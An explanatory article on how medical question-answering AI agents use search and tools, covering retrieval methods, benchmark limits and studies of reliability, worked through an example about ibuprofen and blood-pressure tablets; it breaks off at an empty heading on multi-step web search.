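# AI agents that answer medical questions with search and other tools, and how reliable they are

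## How a medical question-answering agent works

A medical question-answering agent is a program that takes a health question in ordinary language, uses other programs to look things up, and replies in ordinary language, usually with references. Physicians consult these agents between patients or at the bedside, and members of the public ask them about symptoms, test results and medicines. The central component is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text and writes its answer piece by piece from the text it receives. More conventional software connects the model to medical literature, websites, clinical calculators, drug databases and sometimes the patient's record. The reliability of an answer depends on the model, these outside resources, and how information passes between them.

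### What the model can do alone

An LLM takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. It picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. If that text included thousands of pages about ibuprofen, the model will usually produce correct sentences about ibuprofen. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone.

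Parametric knowledge is often good enough for stable textbook facts, but it goes out of date because the parameters stay fixed after training until the developer trains the model again. If a drug regulator issues a warning a month after training ends, the model will keep producing the old advice as fluently as before.

The reader also can't trace an answer from a model without search back to its source, because nothing in the model's parameters links a sentence to the textbook page behind it. A user can ask for a reference, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text. The result can be a citation with a plausible title and authors, attributed to a real journal that never published the paper.

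### From one search to a loop

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called the retriever ranks passages from a collection of documents, the corpus, by their relevance to the question. The most relevant passages go into the model's input before it answers. Readers can open the sources, and developers can add new guidelines to the corpus without retraining anything. The simplest version searches only once before answering, so it can't search again if it retrieves the wrong passages.

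An agent is an LLM running in a loop in which it chooses tool calls, reads the results and decides when to answer. The loop goes like this:

1. The software puts the user's question into the model's input, along with the developer's instructions and a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it needs.
2. The model writes a reply, a question back to the user, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to an outside program, such as `check_interaction("ibuprofen", "lisinopril")`.
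3. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the request. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The harness adds the result to the model's input as text.
5. The model continues from this longer input. It may make another call, often with arguments that it could not have filled in before the last result arrived.
6. At some point the model stops calling tools and writes its answer, with citations to the texts that came back.

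*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes this division of labour between model and harness and traces it to ReAct, an early design that alternated written reasoning with actions such as searches. Step 5 separates an agent from fixed RAG. A single search in the user's own words cannot answer multi-hop questions, which need several look-ups, each using the result of the one before.

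Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it runs in a loop, calls outside tools, keeps memory across steps, or has several modules with separate roles. Ahn requires the system to pursue a goal through repeated rounds of action and observation, revising its plan as it goes. A model that calls one calculator and then answers is an agent under the survey's definition but a "tool-using LLM" under Ahn's. Comparing results for "agents" across papers therefore requires checking what each system could do.

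### One question, followed through the loop

Suppose someone writes: "I take tablets for my blood pressure. Is ibuprofen safe for my back pain?" This yes-or-no question has no single answer.

Ibuprofen, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), relieves pain by blocking the production of prostaglandins. Prostaglandins also help the body shed salt and keep blood flowing into the kidney's filters, so ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, in some people, sharply reduce kidney function.

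The risk of taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets depends first on which tablets the person takes. ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril, and angiotensin receptor blockers such as losartan, widen the vessels that carry blood out of the kidney's filters, which lowers the pressure inside them. Diuretics reduce the volume of fluid in circulation, and ibuprofen narrows the vessels that carry blood into the filters. Together, these three effects can leave the filters without the pressure they need to work. The US prescribing label for ibuprofen warns that combining an NSAID with an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker can worsen kidney function in patients who are elderly, short of fluid (including because of diuretics) or already have poor kidney function. This can lead to acute kidney failure, though the effects are usually reversible. The label also warns that NSAIDs can weaken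 the blood-pressure effect of these drugs and of beta blockers. The interaction is weaker with amlodipine, a common tablet from another class. A healthy 40-year-old who takes only amlodipine and wants two days of ibuprofen is therefore at much lower risk than a 74-year-old with weak kidneys who takes lisinopril and a diuretic.

The message contains none of the facts that would tell these two people apart. An agent has to get them from somewhere.

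| Missing fact | Where the agent could get it | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which tablets | The patient's record, a pharmacy list, or a question back to the person | The list still shows a drug that the person has stopped, or lacks painkillers bought over the counter |
| Kidney function | A blood result from the record, then a calculator | The blood test is old, or the call contains a wrong unit, age or sex |
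| Age | The record, or a question back | The account belongs to a daughter who is asking for her mother |
| How the drugs interact | A drug database or the official label | The database covers pairs of drugs and misses the combination of three |
| Current advice | A search of guidelines or the web | The top result is outdated, or comes from a site selling something |

Suppose the person has connected her medical record. The agent requests her medication list and gets back lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic. It then requests her age, sex and latest kidney test, and learns that she is a 74-year-old woman whose creatinine level was 1.4 milligrams per decilitre eight months ago. It passes these to a calculator, which applies the standard equation and returns an estimated filtration rate of about 39 (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). A rate that stays below 60 for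 three months counts as chronic kidney disease. The agent now has the information it needs to query the drug database, and a search on ibuprofen and her two medications returns the label's warning. In a good answer, the agent tells her not to take ibuprofen before speaking to a pharmacist or doctor, and explains why in a sentence or two. It also mentions paracetamol (acetaminophen) as the usual alternative to ask about, checks that the medication list is current, and links to the label.

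A plain LLM might have given much the same warning in general terms, with a list of conditions such as "if you have kidney problems" for her to check herself. Fixed RAG would have added a source, but neither would have found out that the warning applied to her. An agent without access to her record could still find out by asking her, and asking may be a more important skill than reading records, since many people will never connect one.

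Each of these steps can fail. The model may skip the tools and answer from what it learned in training that occasional ibuprofen is fine for most people, which is true but doesn't address her case. It may put a wrong argument in a call. With "male" in place of "female", the same calculator returns about 53 instead of 39, and nothing in the result looks odd. The tool may work correctly on bad data. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced a feature that connects medical records to the company's chatbot, cautions that a medication may remain on the list after the user stops taking it. The agent may also stop after checking lisinopril but before checking the diuretic, misread a correct result, or cite a source that does not support the sentence it is attached to.

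The harm can then take two forms. If the agent tells this woman to go ahead, it makes an error of commission, which means recommending an action that is inappropriate for the patient. If it discusses her back pain sensibly but never mentions her kidneys, it makes an error of omission, which means leaving out something she needed. Omissions are harder for her to notice because every sentence in the answer may be true.

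An agent is more likely to make a mistake when a question takes more steps to answer. If an agent needs five steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Real agents may do better than this if a strange result prompts them to try again, or worse if an early mistake leads to later ones.

Ahn reports that Ferber and colleagues tested separate steps of a cancer-care agent's work on 20 fictional cases. The agent used the correct tool in 56 of the 64 places that required one. Of 245 separate parts of its responses, 223 were clinically correct and six were potentially harmful. Its citations were less reliable, with 194 of 257 matching the statement they were attached to. Tools clearly helped, since the agent's answers covered 87.2% of what they should have, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now an old model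 and the patients were invented, so these figures are poor estimates of how often a current agent fails. They do show why a single accuracy score is not enough, since an evaluator who checked only the clinical content would have missed most of the citation errors.

### Products and their users

The products fall roughly into two groups, clinical AI tools and general-purpose models. Clinical AI tools are built for clinicians and usually combine an LLM with retrieval over medical sources. General-purpose models are available to anyone, for any use.

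OpenEvidence is the most prominent clinical tool in the United States. It licenses content from medical journals, requires the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, and is free for clinicians because drug and device companies pay for advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that the company was offering free deployment across whole hospital systems, with a connection to electronic health records. UpToDate Expert AI adds an LLM to UpToDate, a reference work that physicians used long before chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT has the best-documented health use of the general-purpose products, and its Health feature can draw on Apple Health data and supported US medical records if the user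 agrees. OpenAI is also trying to attract physicians with a free version, according to an April 2026 headline in EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the other general-purpose models that researchers most often compare with the clinical tools.

The best count of clinicians who use such an agent comes from a study of OpenEvidence that Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. It covered about 952,000 clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians. They asked about 271 million questions from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the data cover only use of the platform, so they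 cannot show whether the answers were right.

Company figures need more care. OpenEvidence told NBC News in May 2026 that about 650,000 US physicians used it, roughly two-thirds of the profession, according to Boing Boing. That is already more than the JAMA study found through June. Two months later, *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) gave the company's estimate as 40% of physicians. Perhaps one number counts everyone who ever signed up and the other counts regular users, but the published figures don't explain the difference. OpenEvidence reported 18 million clinical consultations for December 2025 in a January release, and its figure for April 2026 was nearly 27 million.

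Surveys also cover the use of other products. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 physician survey, 81% of respondents used AI professionally, although TechTarget gives 72% for the same survey. Both figures include tasks such as writing up visits and billing. The AMA reports that nearly 40% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, the use closest to question answering. That share has risen 26 percentage points since 2024.

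*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June, which found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% turn to AI chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in a KFF poll of 2024. Another KFF poll found that many of these users, particularly younger ones, turn to chatbots because care is expensive or hard to get, so some of them have no clinician to check the answer before they take a medicine.

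Older people, for whom the ibuprofen question is most dangerous, are less likely to ask a chatbot about health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 17% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 44% of adults under 30. This may be changing, since NORC's follow-up survey, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found some of the biggest increases in use among adults aged 45 and older.

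OpenAI's own figures, which outsiders cannot check, are much larger because they cover the whole world. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (OpenAI, January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care each day. By July, the company's figure was more than 300 million a week.

### What exam scores measure

Developers have long used exam results to advertise their models' medical ability. The best-known test, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, including the American one. In a typical question, the model reads a paragraph about a patient and picks the diagnosis or the next step from a few options. The score is the percentage of correct answers. It measures whether a model can recall medical facts and apply them to a tidy written case.

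Leading models now choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the scores do little to distinguish between them. Some high scores may also reflect memorization of the test. Spichak reports that when NYU Langone researchers used MedQA in a 2026 comparison of clinical tools and general-purpose models, peer reviewers objected that the general-purpose models had already trained on the answers.

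Even without that problem, the exam format removes most of an agent's work. An exam version of the ibuprofen question might describe a 74-year-old woman who takes lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide and has a rising creatinine level two weeks after starting a new painkiller, then ask which drug is responsible. The text gives her age, medicines and kidney test result, and the right answer is one of the options. A model can get full marks without calling a tool, noticing a missing fact, asking a question or writing an answer clear enough for a worried person to understand.

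*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers and researchers test clinical tools largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions, while physicians send these tools millions of real questions each week. In the JAMA data, 33.1% of physicians' questions concerned treatment and only 13.9% diagnosis, yet most published evaluations concentrate on diagnosis and exam questions, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article from the medical AI site iamedicale. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the physician's own field, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

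Newer tests, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, use free-form answers and score them against a rubric, a list of criteria with points that physicians write in advance. This format is much closer to advice, and it can catch an answer that never mentions the kidneys. But a developer still can't tell from a score for the final text whether the agent looked up the wrong patient, used a stale blood test or got lucky. Ahn proposes that evaluators also record which tool the agent chose, the arguments it passed to the tool, whether the evidence was relevant, whether the citations matched the claims, any harmful omissions, and whether the system abstained when it should have.

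## Retrieving medical documents and using them in an answer

Retrieval improves an answer only if the search returns information the model lacked and the model then uses it. Each condition fails more often than one might expect.

Before anyone asks a question, developers choose a corpus, split it into passages and build an index. The system later puts the k top-ranked passages into the model's input, where k is a set number such as 5. An agent can use this pipeline as one of its tools and call it several times, as the next section explains.

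### Choosing and splitting the corpus

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 90 searched biomedical literature and 68 searched clinical guidelines. Websites, patient records and textbooks were much less common. Many systems combine several kinds of source. For example, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical papers, along with 18 textbooks, a medical education site, Wikipedia and 723,000 passages from guidelines.

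The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary writing about medicines mentions what a drug is good for roughly twice as often as the limits on its safe use. LLMs have the same imbalance, although the official US drug labels don't. The woman who asked about ibuprofen needs a warning that is on the label, so a corpus of labels would serve her better than a much larger collection of articles about back pain.

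A broad corpus also gives the retriever more irrelevant text to return by mistake. One of the patient questions in the evaluation by Kim and colleagues was "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" The search returned text about Poison Ivy, the comic-book villain, and the model Llama-3.1-8B described her.

The system then splits each document into passages, because a guideline may run to hundreds of pages and the retriever needs smaller units to rank. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) used passages of 1,024 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Neighbouring passages shared 100 tokens, so that a sentence at the boundary would appear whole in at least one of them. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) instead split UK government public health guidance at its headings. It attached the full chain of headings to each passage, which keeps a paragraph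 that begins "Do not give this to children under two" connected to the name of the medicine.

Feldman and colleagues found that the correct passage ranked much lower in search results once it exceeded 700 to 800 words, probably because long passages mix several topics. But very short passages can separate a recommendation from its exceptions.

### Ranking by keywords

The older way to rank passages is to count shared words. The index lists, for every word, the passages that contain it. The standard scoring formula is BM25, which adds up a score for each word in the question:

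score = sum over question words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average passage length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. In a common version, IDF equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. Developers set k₁ (unrelated to the k above) and b.

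Suppose a corpus has a million passages, of which 2,000 contain "ibuprofen", 100,000 contain "pain" and 900,000 contain "is". Their inverse document frequency (IDF) weights are then about 6.2, 2.3 and 0.1. One mention of "ibuprofen" therefore adds more to a passage's score than one mention of "pain", and "is" adds almost nothing.

The rest of the formula keeps a passage from ranking high just because it repeats a word or is long. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) sets k₁ to 0.9 and b to 0.4. With these values, one occurrence in a passage of average length multiplies the word's weight by 1.0, two occurrences by 1.31 and ten by 1.74. The multiplier cannot exceed 1.9. In a passage twice the average length, the multiplier for one occurrence is 0.84.

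BM25 is fast and handles drug names well. But it can't match different words for the same thing, so a search for "water tablets" and "heart attack" will miss a passage that uses only "diuretics" and "myocardial infarction".

### Ranking by meaning

Embeddings address this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and a neural network called an encoder produces it. Training adjusts the encoder until texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions, if one thinks of each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The retriever then compares the question's arrow q with each passage's arrow p, usually by cosine similarity:

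similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

MedCPT is the best-known medical retriever. Kim and colleagues surveyed 29 papers on medical RAG and found that 28% used it, more than any other retriever. It has one encoder that turns questions into vectors and another that does the same for articles, both trained on PubMed's search logs. Training made each query's vector more similar to those of the articles paired with it in the logs and less similar to those of other articles. A developer runs the article encoder over the whole corpus once and stores the results, so only the question needs encoding when a user asks it.

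Closeness in meaning does not reliably indicate relevance. Passages about different drugs, such as lisinopril and losartan, can have very similar embeddings, and so can sentences with opposite claims about whether a drug is safe in pregnancy.

Even so, 84% of the studies that described their retrieval method in the review by Yang and colleagues used embeddings alone, while 5% used keywords alone and 11% combined the two. The results in *Healthier LLMs* suggest that many of the studies using embeddings alone could easily have improved their retrieval by adding keyword ranking. The test had 7,929 questions about UK guidance, each with one correct passage. BM25 ranked that passage first for 65% of the questions, and MedCPT did so for 24%. The experiment may have been unfair to MedCPT, since it appears to have used the question encoder for the passages too. But adding keyword ranking improved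 all eight embedding models in the test, including the best, a general-purpose model called NV-Embed-v2, which went from 76% to 80%.

### Combining the two lists

BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit, while cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so adding the two makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in each list:

score = sum over lists of 1 / (60 + rank)

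If the label's warning about ibuprofen and ACE inhibitors ranks third in both the keyword and embedding lists, its score is 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317. A passage recommending ibuprofen for back pain that ranks first by keywords but tenth by embeddings scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, so the warning ranks slightly higher. Without the 60 added to each rank, the warning would score 0.67 and the back-pain passage 1.10, so the back-pain passage would rank higher. The constant makes the method favour passages that both lists rank fairly high over those that only one list ranks at the top.

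The software then pastes the top k passages into the model's input, usually with an instruction to use them and a label on each so that the model can cite it. A larger k makes it more likely that the right passage is included, but it also adds more irrelevant text. Most of the models that Feldman and colleagues tested did best with three or five passages.

Simple rules can help before any ranking starts. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, the system checked the question for a drug name. If it found one, it searched only that drug's entry in LiverTox, a reference work on liver damage from medicines, and passed the five best passages to the language model. This prevents the retriever from confusing one drug with another, but it doesn't help when the person doesn't name the drug and writes only "my blood pressure tablets".

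### Early gains and a large disappointment

The study that did most to popularize medical RAG was published in 2024 by Xiong and colleagues. It introduced MIRAGE, a benchmark drawn from five sets of multiple-choice questions, and MedRAG, a toolkit for testing retrieval on them. The study tested 41 combinations of corpus, retriever and LLM. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, retrieval in the best case raised accuracy by 18% over chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without looking anything up. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had much less medical knowledge than current models.

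In June 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a broader version of the experiment and got a very different result. They tested five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten question sets that included both exam questions and questions from the public. They compared BM25, a simpler keyword method, MedCPT and a fusion of BM25 with MedCPT, as well as four corpora: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, doctors' answers on a consultation website, and Yahoo Answers, where anyone could reply.

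Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. On open-ended questions, which were scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with a reference answer, the largest average gain for any model was 1.18 points. The main exception was a set of expert questions written from PubMed papers, where searching PubMed raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 21.65 to 27.43.

Adding retrieved text lowered some multiple-choice scores. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to 72.3% at best, and to 68.6% with PubMed abstracts. Llama-3.1-70B gained half a point with PubMed but lost four points with the consultation website. It also scored higher with Yahoo Answers (86.5%) than with medical textbooks (83.6%). Yahoo Answers is unlikely to be the better source of exam facts, so the model probably used little from either source, and the scores differed mainly because the textbook passages distracted it more.

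A smaller experiment in the same paper tested this idea on 100 research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, for which random guessing would average 33%. It included only questions for which an LLM judge found that every retriever had returned enough information to answer. With passages from BM25, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% to 66%, while that of Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, fell from 38% to 35%. Mixing in 20 unrelated documents lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy to 26%.

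### Where the pipeline loses information

In November 2025, Kim and colleagues separated the retriever's failures from the model's by having people check each stage. They used 100 real questions patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers. With retrieval, each model received the top 16 passages that MedCPT found.

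The researchers broke each question's reference answer into "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs, and got 1,925 in total. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments. They checked passages against must-have statements (30,800 judgments), matched the models' references to passages (26,032), judged whether individual statements in the answers were true (15,970) and looked for each must-have statement in the answers (7,700).

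Three measures describe the search:

- **Precision@k** is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one must-have statement, even partially.
- **Miss@k** is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant.
- **Coverage@k** is the share of must-have statements that at least one of the top k passages supports.

A good answer to the ibuprofen question might have four must-have statements: the danger to the kidneys, the effect on blood pressure, the advice to ask a pharmacist first, and paracetamol as an alternative. If four of the 16 passages describe the danger to the kidneys and the other 12 support nothing on the list, Precision@16 is 25% and the question doesn't count as a miss. Coverage@16 is also 25%, because all four relevant passages support the same statement.

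| Measure, top 16 passages | All questions | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 22% | 28% | 15% |
| Miss | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Coverage | 33% | 40% | 26% |

The search found nothing useful for almost a third of the questions. It did worse on exam-style questions, probably because long case histories contain many details that lead the search away from the main point. However, the standard for relevance was strict. An accurate, on-topic passage still failed if it supported none of the required statements.

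The models then used the passages poorly. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant (precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages it had received (recall). It cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. Llama-3.1-8B had a precision of 43% and a recall of 28%.

The final answers were slightly worse with retrieval than without it. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell six points from 68%, and Llama's fell one point from 39.5%. Completeness, the share of must-have statements that an answer covered, fell 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama.

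These changes are modest. A six-point drop on 200 questions is a net loss of 12 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were true. But the same expert judged all four answers to a question, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

When the search found support for a must-have statement and the model cited it, completeness rose from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. When the search found no support, completeness fell from 64.2% to 62.1% for GPT-4o and from 51.3% to 44.8% for Llama. Without a useful passage, the models left out some facts that they had included when answering without search.

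Some of the errors came from accurate passages about something else. GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 nanograms per millilitre to be normal, then changed its answer after retrieval, apparently because a passage gave 25 as the upper limit in a different context. When asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, it answered 400 mg. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as their standard adult dose, but a standard dose isn't necessarily the safest for a particular person.

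### Filtering and query reformulation

Kim and colleagues also tried two fixes. The first was evidence filtering, in which a second model reads each retrieved passage and discards any that don't help answer the question. Llama-3.1-8B did this badly without extra training, so they trained it on 3,200 of the experts' relevance labels. Even then, about 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant, and it discarded about a third of the relevant ones.

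The second was query reformulation. The model first drafts an answer without any documents, and the retriever then searches for passages that resemble this draft rather than the original question. A draft answer to a long case history tends to name the likely disease and the relevant treatment, which are better search terms than the patient's age and occupation. On one set of exam questions, the filter rated 32% of the passages found this way as relevant, compared with 13% for the original questions. However, a wrong draft could lead the retriever to passages that support the wrong diagnosis.

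Neither repair gave consistent gains alone, but the two worked better together. Llama-3.1-8B improved by up to 12 points over its score without retrieval on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and by up to 8.2 points on MedXpertQA, a harder set that includes questions in the style of specialist exams. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets. It gained nothing on three easier sets, where it already scored at least 86% without retrieval.

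The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each is the best result across six values of k, chosen on the same questions used to compute the score. All five test sets were multiple-choice, so nobody checked whether the repairs also fixed the problems the experts had found in free-text answers.

### Why the studies disagree

The models may have been too weak to use what they read, but this can't fully explain the disappointing results, because the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did very well with retrieval in other studies.

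| Study | Questions | Corpus | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 59 questions about US preventive-care guidelines | Those guidelines | 35% | 71% |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Three sets of medical exam questions | PubMed abstracts | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | Exam-style questions | Papers, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia | 49.4% | 45.8% |

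The type of question explains much of the difference. The answer to a question about what a particular guideline recommends is in one passage, which the model may never have learned. An exam question usually requires the model to reason from a patient's history to a diagnosis using textbook facts it already knows, and there may be no single passage that answers it.

Retrieval also depends on what the corpus covers. In *Healthier LLMs*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.9% with retrieval on multiple-choice questions about UK guidance, while GPT-4.5, a far larger model, scored 92.5% without it. But an LLM had written each question from a passage in the corpus, so the corpus always contained the answer. Real users also ask questions that the corpus doesn't cover.

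Retrieval can help even when the corpus isn't closely matched to the questions. *MRAG* (Zhu, 2026) searched only Wikipedia and PubMed and still found that retrieval made models more reliable on a range of tasks in English and Chinese, though long answers became slightly harder to read. The size of the benefit depended on the retriever, the model and the prompt.

Small details of the setup may affect scores more than retrieval does. Nourbakhsh and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA without retrieval, while Kim and colleagues reported 52.8%. The two teams sampled different questions, but the 28-point gap is more than twice as large as any change that either paper reports from retrieval for this model on this exam. The direction of change within each study is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison of scores between them.

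For open-ended answers, Nourbakhsh and colleagues mainly used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording of a reference answer reappears in the same order. If the reference answer were "Do not take ibuprofen with your tablets", the answer "Take ibuprofen with your tablets" would score highly, and a correct answer in different words would score poorly. Retrieval could therefore make answers safer or more dangerous without changing the score much.

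Accuracy alone can make retrieval look much better than it is, because the model sometimes answers correctly without its help. Sivakumar and colleagues checked whether the retrieved text contained the answer and found that 33.9% of responses were "lucky guesses", in which the model was right even though the retriever had failed.

Multiple-choice tests also don't show how models behave in longer answers. When Feldman and colleagues removed the answer options, the medium-sized and large models still covered the key guidance about 90% of the time. But an LLM judge found that even the best model kept strictly to the guidance in only 64% of its answers. The rest added advice from elsewhere, often from other passages in the prompt. The judge saw only one reference passage, so some of these additions may have been correct.

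All of these are research systems built from standard parts. Commercial clinical tools use their own corpora and retrievers, and some have achieved strong results, which a later section covers. Weak results from a standard pipeline therefore don't show that retrieval in general works poorly.

### Rare cases, new drugs and revised guidelines

Retrieval should help most when the answer isn't in the model's training data, and the clearest case is a drug approved after training ended. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu, Wu and Zou in which six leading LLMs consistently did badly on questions about newly approved drugs. The study shows a gap in the models' knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much of that gap retrieval would close.

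Retrieval may also help with old but obscure facts. *MDIA* (2026) examined one diagnostic system's zero-scoring answers on HealthBench Professional, a version of OpenAI's HealthBench for clinicians, and attributed 62.8% of them to missing knowledge. The examples include a 2017 update on preventing heart infections and a 2004 analysis of tube feeding. The model could have seen both in training, but perhaps not often enough to remember them. The paper proposes guideline retrieval as the next step but hasn't yet tried it.

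The best evidence on a more recent model comes from *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients whose treatment fell outside normal guidelines, each asking for the next step in the patient's care. They changed details such as age and added unrelated illnesses so that the model couldn't simply match the question to the report. Physicians checked every question. The corpus contained 53,617 case reports, including the ones behind the questions.

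GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested both with and without retrieval in the studies described here, got 56% right without it and up to 82% with it. A capable model has less to gain from retrieval on familiar exam questions, but it may make better use of documents that contain information new to it. With the best retrieved reports, GPT-5.2 even outscored medical models that had been given the correct report directly.

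The 82% calls for some caution because GPT-5.2 extracted the original questions, took the test and graded the answers, although physicians agreed with 93 of the 100 grades they checked. The corpus also always held a report with the right answer, which a doctor with a very unusual patient can't count on. Even so, most of the 15 retrievers tested ranked that report first less than half the time.

Models also made many errors when the researchers gave them the correct report. For GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 40% of these errors came from answering a different question, such as recommending several treatments when asked for the next step. Some of these answers may have been medically reasonable despite being marked wrong, but omitting a condition that the report placed on a treatment was also a common error.

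Revised guidelines pose a harder problem, because the model has often learned the old advice well. The European Association of Urology's 2025 guideline dropped its recommendations for sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug, after the drug lost its US approval for urinary tract cancers. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show how a model can keep recommending a treatment and justify it with evidence that was valid under the earlier guideline. Retrieval can supply the new text if the corpus is up to date. A later section on source quality discusses outdated corpora.

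A model given the relevant text of a new guideline can still give an incomplete or incorrect recommendation. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between old and new versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, then asked for the current recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes, gave a clinically correct recommendation for 91.6%, and fully incorporated only 77.9%. For the remaining changes, it omitted or misstated something, such as which patients the new advice covers or how strongly the guideline recommends it.

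Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses from the study and judged 144 of them incomplete. An incomplete answer can still be safe, but they judged 61 of the 144 clinically incorrect as well. The sample overrepresented certain kinds of change, so these proportions won't hold everywhere.

Zeng and colleagues also tried telling a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put the new evidence ahead of the old. The share of responses that still contained outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The model still missed details of the new advice, and the share of responses that fully incorporated it rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

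GPT-5.6 Sol is already behind the newest models, and larger models did better in this test, so today's best would probably score higher. But the researchers gave every model the right text, which a working system would have to find first. If a retriever found the current guideline 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol then handled the text as well as it did here, the system would fully apply about 70% of the changes.

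## Searching the web in several steps

The first results of a search often give an agent better words for the next one.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's daughter writes that her mother takes Zestoretic and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her. The agent's first search shows that Zestoretic combines lisinopril with hydrochlorothiazide. A second search, on those two drugs and ibuprofen, brings up an article about the "triple whammy", doctors' nickname for taking an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an NSAID together. A third search, on the nickname, finds studies of how often the combination damages the kidneys. The daughter had no reason to know the nickname, so a single search using her own words might not have found any of these studies.

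### The search loop

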